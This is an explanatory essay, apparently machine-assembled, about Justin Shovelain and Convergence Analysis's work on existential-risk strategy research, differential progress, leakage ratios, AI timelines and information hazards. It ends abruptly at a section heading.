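# Justin Shovelain on existential risk strategy and differential technological progress

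## Who Justin Shovelain is, and how to choose what to research

Justin Shovelain is a strategy researcher and a co-founder of Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies how to lower existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Common candidates include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all the intellectual tasks a human can. Much of the thinking about such risks comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then do it. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that people in the far future matter a great deal. Extinction would prevent those people from ever living.

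Justin Shovelain's profile on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that opened in 2009, lists a master's in computer science and bachelor's degrees in computer science, mathematics and physics. It also lists sixteen years of work, and the newest post on the page dates from May 2025, so he started in about 2009. He has worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (still called the Singularity Institute in his early years), the Center for Applied Rationality, the conference series EA Global and the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Some of his early LessWrong comments concern decision theory. The page *All of JustinShovelain's Comments + Replies* includes his offer to explain updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should pick the best policy in advance for everything it might observe. Another user told him to go ahead only if he could be as clear in text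 as he had been in person.

Convergence Analysis grew out of a collaboration between Shovelain and David Kristoffersson that ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024). It relaunched in March 2024 with ten people and a new focus on AI scenarios and governance. Kristoffersson is its chief executive, and Shovelain calls himself co-founder and researcher. The original agenda was more abstract. On its donation page, the organisation describes its core activity as interdisciplinary basic research into how advanced technologies endanger civilization and how to reduce the danger. It calls this strategy research.

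### From a value to an action

People who want to lower existential risk through research must first decide what kind of question to work on. *A case for strategy research* (2019), by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, addresses that decision and also served as a public justification for founding Convergence. Siebe Rozendal wrote the text as a research assistant, Shovelain provided many of the ideas, and Kristoffersson did much of the editing.

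The authors sort research by how directly it bears on action. Values research, which is roughly ethics, is the least direct. Suppose it leads someone to longtermism, and from there to the goal of minimising existential risk. The next step is strategy research, which the authors define as "High-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". Here it might involve working out how to divide money and people between AI, pathogens and nuclear war, given how large each risk is and how soon it could arrive. If the resulting plan includes reducing competition around human-level AI, tactics research would address a more specific question, such as how to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. The authors don't answer that question, but if the answer were a regular meeting between technical experts from both countries, implementation would mean inviting them.

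Two other kinds of research support this sequence. The authors use "informing research" for finding facts such as the size of each risk, which people must estimate before they can divide a budget between risks. Improvement research makes the rest of the work better, for example by borrowing a model from economics or spotting a consideration that everyone had missed. The authors count both as strategy research when they serve a strategic question. This broad definition makes later disputes about whether strategy research has been useful harder to settle.

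People who skip the strategic level still act on a strategy, but they haven't examined it. The authors' example of a naive strategy is to notice that something seems important and try to persuade influential people of it. If the campaigners in the example had approached the wrong officials, or the right ones with a clumsy message, they could have made both governments less willing to take existential risk seriously. Such mistakes are hard to reverse. The authors think a mistaken strategy paper does less damage because its recommendations are general and someone has time to correct them before anyone acts.

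### When strategy research pays

Rozendal and colleagues argue that strategy research makes most sense for a community that knows roughly what it wants, doesn't expect to change its mind about that, and doesn't yet know how to get it. They thought the existential risk community of 2019 fitted this description. With strategic clarity, its members would know who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might unfold from them, which sequences of actions make good plans, and how to rank those plans. They would also know that they had missed nothing important. Rozendal and colleagues judged that the field had only a basic grasp of each. As evidence that research can help, they point out that people in the field changed what they worked on after realising that AI might be an existential risk, and again after realising the same about synthetic biology.

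They picture the cumulative value of each level of research as an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because people who are unsure about the level above spend much of their effort on questions that will turn out not to matter. Researchers in a young field also haven't agreed on its concepts or central questions, and moral philosophy can't fix that. Later, answers from the level above rule out irrelevant questions, each good result suggests several new ones, and value grows quickly. Eventually researchers have either solved the big questions or found them intractable, and an extra hour of work does more good one level down. Their rule of thumb is therefore to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In 2019, they believed that level was strategy.

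The 2019 paper gives no equation for the curve, but a logistic function has the right shape. As an invented example, suppose a level of research is worth 100 units when complete and 100/(1 + e^(−0.1(*x* − 50))) units after *x* researcher-years. One more year of work adds about 0.18 units after 10 years, 2.5 after 50 years, and 0.18 again after 90 years. If values research is at year 90, strategy at year 30 and tactics at year 10, the next year of strategy research adds about 1.05 units, while a year of either of the others adds 0.18. In this example, the next year is best spent on strategy research, which is what the paper recommends.

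A researcher who sees strategy work yielding little can't tell from the yield alone whether the field is young or worn out, a difficulty the authors don't discuss. The slope is the same at year 10 and year 90, but another forty years of work add 48 units from year 10 and fewer than 2 from year 90.

The rule applies only to the next unit of effort. Moral philosophers who already know their subject may do best to keep working on it, and the authors want some people to work on tactics and even implementation right away, since trying things out can also resolve strategic questions. They also use the model to answer the common complaint that effective altruists think and discuss a great deal but do too little. They reply that action will increase as clarity does. That was a reasonable reply in 2019, but people could give it in any year, and the model has no test for when the thinking should stop.

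### What strategy researchers do all day

A follow-up post, *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020), divides strategy research into four components. It combines passages by Shovelain, Rozendal, Kristoffersson and Michael Aird, who posts as MichaelA. Aird later wrote that he had refined and communicated the framework rather than come up with it.

Researchers first map the space by listing the available interventions and the consequences worth thinking about. Once they have a few options, they can look for others between them, beyond them or in a quite different direction. For instance, a hybrid of two interventions might keep the strengths of both, or an exaggerated version of one might work better than the original.

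The next step is constructing strategies. The authors warn against evaluating interventions one at a time, because people will use several together and the order matters. Their example is a choice between funding doctorates in biosecurity, recruiting senior researchers into the field, and introducing biosecurity experts to policymakers. Each looks modest alone, but they might do much more in combination. The order matters here because introductions are of little use until there are experts to introduce.

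Modelling causality then connects each package of interventions to the outcomes people care about, and prioritizing means comparing the packages by expected value. The authors expect the best strategies to be far better than typical ones, as with startups, so a careful comparison should be worth the effort. They treat the four components as rough stages and expect researchers to move back and forth between them.

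One reader asked what was new in this. Aird replied that a good framework often seems intuitive. He gave the example of economics, where everyone knows that people buy more when prices fall, yet stating this explicitly has led economists to results that nobody would have guessed. That's fair, but it suggests checking whether the Convergence framework has also led to a surprising result. In the same thread, Aird guessed that modelling causality was the hardest component. He added that mapping is harder than it looks, because people easily mistake the part of a space they have mapped for the whole.

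*Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* (MichaelA, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2020) gives a worked example of the third component. Aird wrote the post, and Shovelain and Kristoffersson helped develop its ideas. The post splits the claim that bioengineering could lead to extinction into steps. Researchers first work out how to make a dangerous pathogen. The knowledge then spreads through publication, theft or an email to the wrong address. Somebody uses it, and a pandemic begins. The pandemic brings down civilization, which never recovers.

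People can intervene at each step. Funders can steer scientists towards safer projects, journals can change what they publish, and governments can restrict access to equipment. Once an outbreak has begun, the capacity to develop treatments quickly may keep it from growing, and refuges may protect enough people and institutions to prevent a collapse. Seed banks help only afterwards, when survivors are trying to farm again.

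The diagrams become more useful when Aird adds the shortcuts. Military scientists could release a pathogen they made themselves, without the knowledge ever spreading. If a pathogen escaped from a laboratory by accident, nobody would have to use it on purpose either. Some disasters could kill everyone directly, with no period of collapse in which seed banks might help.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shortcut can matter. Suppose that a laboratory has made a dangerous pathogen. The knowledge spreads with probability 0.5, someone then uses it with probability 0.1, and that use starts a pandemic with probability 0.5. Multiplying these gives a 2.5% chance of a pandemic. Suppose also that one pandemic in ten leads to collapse, and that one collapse in five is permanent. The risk of existential catastrophe by this route is then 0.05%, and a publication rule that halves the spread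 of knowledge halves the risk. If there is also a 5% chance that the pathogen escapes by accident and starts a pandemic, the total risk rises to 0.15%, and the same publication rule removes only a sixth of it. Work on preventing collapse or improving the odds of recovery would reduce the risk from both routes.

This is about as close as the framework comes to passing the test of surprise. It doesn't provide the probabilities. Aird presents the diagrams as "somewhat novel" in how they collect and frame ideas that already existed or were intuitive. He designed them for fast catastrophes, such as wars and pandemics, and they leave out feedback, such as how a near miss might make everyone more careful about the next piece of research.

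### Have the big questions run out?

Rozendal and colleagues put strategy research near the beginning of the steep part of the S-curve. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their post, Max put it near the end. He believed that many crucial considerations, which would radically change how valuable some major aim is, remained to be found. But he doubted that people could reliably find more of them by the methods that had worked so far. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had invested in such research for years, and if more of it were still very valuable, Max would have expected to be able to name more results from the previous five years. The remaining questions seemed to him either intractable or answerable only by people who knew a particular institution from the inside.

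He wanted to see more of what he called easy wins, such as better data on the inputs and outputs of AI research, a list of capability milestones that forecasters could use, or interviews with US officials about how they understand AI. He was only modestly confident, and wrote that he had thought about the post for one minute and about the wider issue for between 1 and 1,000 hours, depending on how one counts.

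Rozendal and Kristoffersson both replied to Max and accepted that research should move back and forth between strategy and tactics more than their scheme suggested. The post had warned that interacting with the world is a risky way to learn while one's strategy is unclear. Max pointed out that a person can work in government, or interview people who do, without pushing for anything, and Rozendal agreed that the warning should have been about trying to change the world. Neither conceded the main point. Rozendal thought that much remained to be done on questions that don't suit academic papers, such as which institutions the world needs to reduce existential risk. Kristoffersson agreed that strategy research with no data and no tactics is useless, but thought that a fairly small amount of either would be enough to support valuable work. He argued that research had produced the idea of existential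 risk reduction in the first place.

Max observed that they were now making different predictions, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable results within a few years. Kristoffersson hoped it would, but added that foundational research may need time. The S-curve again makes a shortage of early results ambiguous, because Max predicted one and Kristoffersson's side should also expect one in a young field.

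Nobody agreed on what would count as a valuable result, so the challenge has no clean outcome. As far as Convergence goes, Max looks mostly right. Its posts of early 2020 on components and causal paths organise considerations that people already had, and neither contains a discovery on the scale of noticing that synthetic biology could end civilization. According to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, its most-read publication of that year was an overview of AI regulation in the United States, China and the European Union. That is useful work, and much closer to Max's easy wins than to the programme of 2019. (The authors could answer that their broad definition covers it.)

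The wider field has a better record. Macrostrategy is the Oxford institute's term for research that looks for crucial considerations about the long-term future. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* partly credits it with broadening work on AI risk well beyond misalignment, the original focus. Some people now try to stop AI systems from helping to engineer pandemics, and others try to measure how far AI is disempowering people. Even partial credit suggests that there were still new considerations to find.

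Readers on LessWrong questioned whether strategy research is tractable. One doubted that it could be worth much when people are so bad at prediction in most of the relevant domains. Convergence replied that strategy research is how one gets better at prediction, which assumes the point in dispute. Another reader asked for an example of a domain that has strategic clarity. The post gives none, and without one it's hard to know how long the early part of the curve usually lasts.

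### What short timelines do to the argument

The authors conceded that strategic insights take time to mature into plans, so the more likely it is that something like human-level AI will arrive soon, the better it is to act on current best guesses. In 2019 they were very uncertain about when such AI would arrive and were reluctant to act as if time were short. They thought many hurried actions, such as raising the alarm without nuance, had serious drawbacks or did harm in the long run. They also thought slower strategies probably had high expected value, even after discounting for the chance of running out of time.

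In a LessWrong comment, Shovelain gives a rule for how large the discount should be. The weight of each possible year is the probability that AGI arrives in that year, multiplied by the difference one can make to its alignment if it does. He calls this a first approximation, since preparing for one date often helps with nearby dates.

The rule can be used to put numbers on the concession. Suppose that AGI arrives either soon or late, and that strategy research is worth 1 unit if it comes soon and 6 if it comes late, while acting on today's best guess is worth 3 either way. If *p* is the probability that AGI comes soon, the research is worth 6 − 5*p*, which is more than immediate action is worth as long as *p* is below 60%. The research is worth 5 if *p* is 20%, but only 2 if *p* is 80%. These values are made up, but any similar set has a break-even probability, and the case made in 2019 depends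 on *p* being below it.

The pace of AI by late 2026 has raised *p*, and Convergence had changed its position before then. Kristoffersson and Cheng cited shorter timelines as a reason for the 2024 relaunch. A year later, Convergence Analysis wrote that AGI might arrive within five years, and that ordinary academic research, advocacy and think-tank work might then no longer be effective. This largely reverses the judgement in the 2019 post, which was written to justify Convergence.

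Fast AI progress may also mean that people don't have to do all the work measured on the S-curve's horizontal axis, which the authors didn't consider. 80,000 Hours think that AI tools for research and forecasting might make macrostrategy easier over time. If so, a strategic question that nobody needs answered until late in the development of AI may be a poor use of a human researcher's time now. A comment under *Which questions can't we punt* makes a rough estimate of how much this matters. It assumes an even chance that AI systems will later do more than a hundred times as much work on such a question, and an even chance that they will add nothing appreciable, perhaps because the one laboratory with the strongest systems never uses them for it. Work done today would then keep about half of its value, a loss that isn't large enough to rule the work out.

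So the general case for strategy research is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2019, and it now depends much more on the question. The authors listed civilization's chances of recovering from a collapse as an open problem, and that one can probably wait for better tools. They also worried that governments would adopt national AI policies too early, in forms that are hard to undo. People need to know, at least roughly, which policies those are before the laws pass.

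## How to test whether a research project lowers the risk

Research meant to reduce a risk can also increase it. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may make the system safer, but it also makes the system easier to sell, and the extra money may bring AGI closer. The usual standard for judging such work is differential progress, which means advancing what reduces risk relative to what increases it, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything.

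In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons as late as possible. He called this approach differential technological development. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later widened the idea to "differential intellectual progress", because they thought a good outcome from AI also depended on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, which aren't technologies.

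Some people were already using the shorter term "differential progress" when Convergence Analysis published a summary of these ideas in 2020. Michael Aird wrote the summary, including its definition of the term, and thanked Shovelain and Kristoffersson for feedback. He dropped the word "intellectual" from Muehlhauser and Salamon's version, so his also covers changes such as the spread of democracy, if that does reduce risk. He tentatively suggested that promoting safer work is often better than obstructing riskier work, since people tend to resist limits on funding and knowledge.

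### Two thresholds

In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), Gooen and Shovelain expressed the principle mathematically. They use the older terms "friendly AI" for an AGI with values that humans would favour and "unfriendly AI" for an AGI without them. In their model, researchers must produce a fixed amount of general AI research before anyone can build AGI, and a fixed amount of safety research before anyone can make it friendly. The result is friendly AI if the field completes the safety research first, and unfriendly AI if it completes the general research first.

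The friendliness ratio is the amount of safety research still needed divided by the amount of AGI research still needed. If 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of AGI research remain, the ratio is 10. A project's leakage ratio is the amount of AGI research it produces per unit of safety research. When the friendliness ratio is 10, a project counts as beneficial only if its leakage ratio is below one tenth. Gooen and Shovelain apply this rule to three imaginary projects. A rat simulation produces 6 units of safety research per unit of AGI research, so its leakage ratio is 0.17 and it does net harm. A mathematics paper produces 11 units of safety research per unit of AGI research, and technical advocacy for friendly AI produces 14, so both count as beneficial.

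The rule is interesting because six to one sounds like a good trade, but it's hard to apply. It treats units of safety and AGI research as directly comparable, yet these units aren't defined precisely, and there's no explanation of how to score a real paper.

They also model a venture, meaning a group that tries to ensure that friendly AI comes first while everyone else keeps working. The model assumes steady yearly rates of research, and that the venture and outsiders don't affect each other's rates. Let *F* and *G* be the safety and AGI research remaining, and *f* the friendliness ratio *F*/*G*. Each year the venture produces *s* units of safety research and leaks *a* units of AGI research, while outsiders produce *S* and *A*. The world then completes the safety research in *F*/(*s* + *S*) years and the AGI research in *G*/(*a* + *A*) years. Safety has to take less time, which works out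 as

*s* > *f·a* + (*f·A* − *S*).

The bracket is what the venture must produce each year even if it leaks nothing, and each unit it leaks adds another *f* units. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders produce 50 units of safety research and 20 of AGI research a year. With *f* at 10, the venture needs more than 150 units a year plus 10 for each unit leaked. If it did only work like the mathematics paper, every project would have an acceptable leakage ratio, but the venture would need to produce more than 1,650 units of safety research a year, or 33 times what outsiders produce.

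Gooen and Shovelain called their example "a bit depressing". They took some comfort from the possibility that the safety threshold is lower than it looks, or that the AGI threshold is higher. They also pointed out that AGI research counts as a leak only if it reaches whoever eventually builds AGI.

### The rule at the margin

The leakage test compares a project with the remaining research, but someone deciding whether to do one more project may care more about how fast the field is already progressing. The following check uses the paper's thresholds and the invented rates, but it isn't in the paper.

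Suppose researchers do 50 units of safety research and 20 of AGI research a year, and AGI would arrive in 10 years, after 500 units of safety research. A project then adds 12 units of safety research and 2 of AGI research. Its ratio of 6 to 1 fails the test, which would class it as harmful. But the project brings AGI forward by only a tenth of a year. In the remaining 9.9 years the rest of the field does 495 units of safety research, and the project's 12 bring the total to 507, which is 7 more than without the project. Any project with a ratio above 2.5 to 1 would also raise the total, because 2.5 to 1 is the field's current ratio of safety research to AGI research.

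Both totals are far short of 2,000. If that threshold is exact, the AI is unfriendly either way and the seven extra units make no difference. If nobody knows where the safety threshold is, the extra units have some value because the threshold might lie between 500 and 507 units. In that case, the project makes the difference, and the true friendliness ratio is about 2.5.

The result changes if the threshold is known to be 2,000 and people are unsure how fast safety research will go. Without the project, safety researchers need to produce 200 units a year to finish in time. With it, they need 200.8, so the project does harm, as the 2015 rule implies. The rule is therefore right for a close race but too strict when safety research is far behind and partial progress might still be enough. Many people who worry about AI think safety research is far behind and are very unsure how much is needed,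 so they should probably pay more attention to the current rates than the rule suggests.

A LessWrong user, jessicat, objected to treating safety and AGI research as separate. jessicat argued that safety researchers are trying to reduce friendly AI to an AGI problem by finding a design that would be friendly if somebody supplied enough general capability. Finding one should take less work than building AGI, and after that, advances in ordinary AI would also be advances towards friendly AI. Gooen replied that the work of finding the design, plus any special capabilities it turned out to need, counts as remaining safety research in the model. If that work is easy, the friendliness ratio is low and leaks matter little.

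jessicat then accepted the framework but split the race into two stages. Safety researchers leak little while they're looking for the design. Once they have it, what remains is mostly capability research, and somebody will almost certainly be able to build unfriendly AI before anyone can build the friendly kind. jessicat therefore wanted a careful group to develop those capabilities in secret. Gooen found the prospect frightening and doubted that the secret would last more than about twenty years. The two-stage version is an improvement on the original, because it lets the leakage ratio change as the field matures. Gooen also hoped that the model was wrong to assume that whichever threshold comes first settles everything. If people have a long time to correct an AGI as it develops, the model isn't very useful.

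### A map of the race

Kristoffersson and Shovelain (2020), in *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*, draw the same race as a map. Shovelain developed the core ideas and Kristoffersson was the lead writer. The world is a point on the map, with its distance from unfriendly AI on the horizontal axis and its distance from friendly AI on the vertical axis. When either distance drops below zero, the world has reached a lasting outcome. In the calculation above, the world starts at (200, 2000), moves 20 to the left and 50 down each year, and reaches unfriendly AI with 1,500 units of safety research still undone. The 12-and-2 project reduces the remaining research to 1,493 units.

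Since nobody knows the world's position, the authors would represent it as a probability distribution instead of a point. The distribution drifts and spreads like a random walk, and the likelihood of each outcome depends on how many paths end in it. The authors don't settle how to measure distance. Their candidates include work hours, bits of information and actual time, and the choice could change which outcome looks nearer.

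The map is most useful for locating disagreements. Two researchers might agree on how a funding programme would change the world's path but disagree about where the path starts, and so about whether the change would come in time. One reader, adamShimi, was considering a move from distributed computing to AI safety and found that the map clarified the choice. Better computing moves the world faster along its present path, while safety research can change the path.

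Siebe Rozendal drew a funding rule from the map. A project should move the field towards the good and bad outcomes in at least the ratio of their distances. If friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10, funders would reject any project that moves the field less than 10 units towards friendly AI for each unit towards unfriendly AI. This is the same as the 2015 rule and has the same weakness at the margin. But Rozendal would also reject any project with a 1% or greater chance of a 10-unit step towards unfriendly AI, which would cover the whole remaining distance. This adds to the 2015 rule because a project can have a good average ratio and still carry a small chance of disaster. He also advised researchers to allow for their tendency to be optimistic about their own projects.

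In 2023 nathanhb questioned whether choosing projects by their ratio matters. He pictured the route to safe AI as a narrow ridge with deadly falls on both sides, which look like shortcuts to wealth and power. The dangerous stretch begins when a greedy person can give an AI internet access, tell it to make money, and succeed. He thought this was only a few years away whatever safety researchers did, so the choice of projects would be irrelevant and might distract from safety research and governance for the dangerous stretch. On the map, he is claiming that every good path runs close to unfriendly AI for a long way. That is a reason not to spend much effort on fine distinctions between projects, but it doesn't show that the distinctions are wrong. Someone choosing between two equally useful projects still has reason to prefer the one that does less to advance unfriendly AI.

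### Preferences as arrows

The map shows where the world is heading but not where people want it to go. In January 2020, Aird wrote up Shovelain's idea of representing these preferences as a vector field. At each point in a space of possible situations, an arrow shows which way a person would like to move and how strongly. If the axes are wealth and security, the arrows might point mostly towards security where it's scarce and turn towards wealth as security becomes plentiful.

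If the arrows in a vector field of someone's preferences all point uphill on some landscape, the landscape's height is that person's utility function, a single score for how good each situation is. Some fields don't fit any landscape. Aird's example is Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. A dealer could keep charging her a little to swap cars in a circle, and she would think each swap was an improvement. Her preferences appear in the vector field as circulation, with arrows that lead around in a loop.

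Shovelain and Aird propose to remove the circulation with the Helmholtz theorem, which splits a suitable field into an uphill part and a circulating part. They would keep the uphill part as the consistent version of the person's preferences. For example, the field (*x* − *y*, *x* + *y*), which isn't in their post, is the sum of (*x*, *y*) and (−*y*, *x*). The arrows (*x*, *y*) point straight away from the origin and are the gradient of (*x*² + *y*²)/2, which becomes the utility function. The method removes the arrows (−*y*, *x*), which run in circles. Someone who followed them once around a circle of radius 1 would count 2π units of improvement and end up back at the start.

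They hadn't implemented this, and were confident of it only for up to three dimensions. Readers pointed to a version for networks of separate options, the Hodge decomposition, which makes it easy to see what the repair loses. If Alice's four preferences are equally strong, they're pure circulation, so the method discards everything known about her taste and leaves her with no preference between any of the cars. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a later post on the same problem, instead proposes adding or removing as few preferences as possible when the options are separate. Dropping one of Alice's four would break the circle and leave her a ranking, though nothing in her choices shows which one to drop.

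Several readers doubted that circulation always needs repair. One argued that a person can reasonably want to keep moving, even in a circle, so cycles are a mistake only in preferences between whole histories of the world. Another pointed out that a group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when every member's are consistent, and would rather understand such cycles than delete them. A third suspected that some cycles come from how people ask the question, because someone who has to rank all four cars at once can't produce one. These are good reasons to find out where a cycle comes from before removing it. Removal is sometimes clearly right, as in the example *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives of an AI assistant whose user is addicted to gambling and keeps losing money because of a cyclic preference.

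### What a ratio leaves out

Other writers have arrived at the ratio independently. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* (2023) applies one to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. Its author counts the method as both alignment and capabilities work, and reports the criticism that it speeds AI up too much for the alignment it provides, because it helps with alignment that sells products and much less with alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The author also expects that many people who join an AI company to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one that's just good enough to defend to their friends. Shovelain commented that the 2015 paper goes further by including the research that still needs to be done.

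Charlie Steiner preferred a different picture in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), that of a technology tree in which each discovery makes certain others easier. Some later discoveries lead to good superintelligent AI and others to bad, and the aim is for humanity to reach a good one first. Whether a piece of research helps depends on which discoveries it makes easier and who else is working on related problems. Steiner worries more about alignment work that makes a wholly new capability possible than about work that makes existing products 5% better.

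Steiner also responds to researchers who think a small contribution will get lost among everyone else's work. His example is robustness, or how well a system copes with unusual inputs. He counted about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at a major 2022 conference, few of them written with superintelligent AI in mind. He guessed that a researcher who did have it in mind would effectively be in a crowd of about ten.

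Steiner told Shovelain that ratios and state spaces summarise the results of decisions about research but hadn't helped him summarise his reasoning. Shovelain agreed that some causal structure determines the ratios and that a technology tree captures part of it. It seems right to combine them this way, because a researcher needs something like the tree to estimate how much a project will leak and something like the ratio to decide whether that's too much.

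*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that the effect of an idea depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so no list of safe technical topics can replace thinking about the users. A newer debate, around *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, is about speeding up only those AI abilities that would help with alignment. One participant argues that philosophy involves some skills that don't help with mathematics, so developers could make an AI better at philosophy without making it much better at mathematics. If that's true, some capability research would pass Gooen and Shovelain's test.

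### Interpretability research

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI system reaches its outputs, and many people consider it essential for safety. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, argue that it can also increase existential risk, because people can more easily improve a system they understand, and more powerful systems bring more risk. Elliot Mckernon wrote the post from Shovelain's ideas.

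Mckernon and Shovelain's best evidence comes from two other researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and LawrenceC, who found two papers on improving capabilities that cited interpretability work by the AI company Anthropic as a core motivation. The researchers who wrote them confirmed this. Mckernon and Shovelain also cite DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which led directly to a stronger model. This is a weaker example because the study concerned how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, which most people wouldn't call interpretability.

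They don't want everyone to leave interpretability research. They think it's much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because developers can use what they learn about planning to make the system plan better. Explanations meant for humans are also safer than explanations meant for AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. Very narrow studies, such as Neel Nanda's analysis of how one network does modular arithmetic, are unlikely to leak much. If someone is going to deploy a superpowerful AI regardless, interpretability becomes more valuable and leaks may no longer matter.

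These are sensible distinctions, but Mckernon and Shovelain don't put even rough numbers on any of them. They suspect that commercial researchers vastly outnumber safety-minded ones, and conclude that the field would lose little if the safety-minded left. If they are right about the imbalance, leaks from safety-minded researchers probably also add little to what companies would learn anyway, unless Steiner is right about the small effective crowd. Some interpretability researchers want more of the effect that Mckernon and Shovelain fear. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* urges the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

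### Which years to prepare for

A project's value also depends on when AGI arrives. Shovelain's timing rule, probability times the difference one can make, comes from a comment on *When you plan according to your AI timelines*. The post leaned towards planning for the futures in which humanity succeeds. Another commenter objected that such futures may need the least help, and suggested measuring the difference one can make as *p* − *p*², where *p* is the probability of doom given AGI in a certain year. This is largest when *p* is 50%.

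The table applies Shovelain's rule to three periods, with made-up numbers. The difference is in percentage points added to the chance of a good outcome. One set of estimates assumes that if AGI comes early, there's too little time to achieve much. The other assumes that few people would be prepared for an early arrival, so each of them would matter more.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Difference if time is the limit | Priority | Difference if few are prepared | Priority |
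|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 30% | 1 | 14% | 3 | 64% |
| In 3 to 10 years | 40% | 3 | 57% | 1 | 29% |
| Later | 30% | 2 | 29% | 1/3 | 7% |

The priority of the earliest period rises from 14% to 64%, even though the probabilities are the same in both cases. People argue much more about the probabilities than about how much difference they could make, which can matter just as much. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* supports considering all three rows, because experts have disagreed about AI timelines for so long that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years.

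Shovelain warns that people may fail to imagine how their plans could go wrong, or how they might improve them later. They may also fudge the estimates to reach a comfortable answer. And because people have different skills, those who follow the rule may prepare for different futures, and their plans may conflict. For instance, a group preparing for AGI in two years might accept a large leak to get a safety method into use, while a group preparing for 2045 is trying to prevent such leaks.

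## How to decide what to publish and whom to strengthen

Researchers who aren't sure about their leakage ratio can still reduce the harm from leaks by choosing what to publish and who sees it. Between February and June 2020, Shovelain and Michael Aird published four posts about this choice, and in July they published another about which people and institutions to help.

The posts build on Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will do harm or help someone to do harm. For example, publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen could help someone to do harm with it.

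Aird sorted the effects of an action by whether the person acting intends them and whether they are good or bad. A downside risk is the chance of an unintended bad effect. Most information hazards are downside risks, since scientists rarely want anyone to misuse their results. But sometimes the harm is intended, as when weapons scientists share a blueprint so that their own army can use it. Some downside risks also don't come from revealing information, such as the risk that a new charity will draw money away from a better one.

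One action can have effects of every kind. Someone who goes into AI safety may intend to make AGI safer and to donate part of a good salary, and may also have interesting conversations they hadn't planned on. The chance that their research leaks to people building unsafe AGI is an information hazard. In *What are information hazards?*, Aird advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology, because the risk depends on the specific information.

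### Between publishing and forgetting

In *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*, Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson had already proposed judging an idea by how large its effects could be and how novel it is. The 2020 posts call these potency and counterfactual rarity. Potency depends on how many people the information could affect, how strongly and for how long. Counterfactual rarity depends on how few people already know it or soon will.

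If information has low potency, there's nothing to worry about. Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson's examples include what you had for breakfast and how to make a cat's hair fluffier. If information is potent but common, it's better to control what people do with it. For example, if everyone knew how to build a nuclear bomb, governments would do better to guard the rare materials. Only information that is both potent and rare calls for decisions about who should know it.

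Suppose an engineer finds a flaw that would let thieves open the electronic locks on a million front doors, and has no sign that anyone else knows about it. The table applies the nine options in the 2020 list to this case.

| Option | What the engineer does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and share the information | Publishes the whole method | The risks turn out to be low |
| Develop it without sharing it yet | Tests other models in private | More results would help the engineer decide |
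| Think more about the risks | Stops testing and estimates how many thieves could use the flaw | A mistake would be hard to undo |
| Frame it to reduce the risks | Writes "How to update your lock" instead of "How to open any door" | The wording affects who reads it and what they do |
| Develop or share only a part | Names the unsafe models but not the flaw | Readers can't work out the rest |
| Share it with some people | Tells the manufacturer | The recipients mean well, keep secrets and can help |
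| Avoid developing or sharing it | Drops the work and tells nobody | No other option is safe enough |
| Monitor other people | Watches for anyone who is close to finding the flaw | A warning would leave time to act |
| Make rediscovery less likely | Destroys the notes and avoids pointing others the same way | The danger is extreme |

The engineer could also use three other ideas from the earlier list: developing a cure, such as a software update; trying to make the groups that will receive the information safer; and keeping a record of the analysis for others who might overlook the risk.

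The middle of the list is attractive, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the engineer publishes today, owners who replace their locks avoid 60 burglaries, but thieves who read the report commit 100 extra ones, a net harm of 40. If the engineer tells the manufacturer and publishes after the update, ten of those 60 burglaries happen during the wait, but thieves commit only 20 extra ones, so the net benefit is 30. Rarity also matters, because if somebody else is certain to publish next week, most of the 100 extra burglaries will happen anyway and publishing a few days earlier adds few.

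In 2025, Microsoft scientists followed a similar course with a real hazard. They had found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognised them. They worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing in *Science* that October, and had IBBIS, an outside biosecurity organisation, vet anyone who wants the sensitive details. Their approach combined a delay, a cure, partial publication and a restricted audience.

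The best-documented use of the 2020 posts is by Nonlinear, an incubator for longtermist projects, which summarised them in 2021 so that its staff would understand information hazards before launching anything. Nonlinear gave the post with the nine options its top priority score of 10, and gave a 1 to the post that maps the categories, which it judged not very useful in practice. The low score seems fair, because the engineer doesn't need to know whether the flaw counts as a downside risk.

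### What secrecy costs

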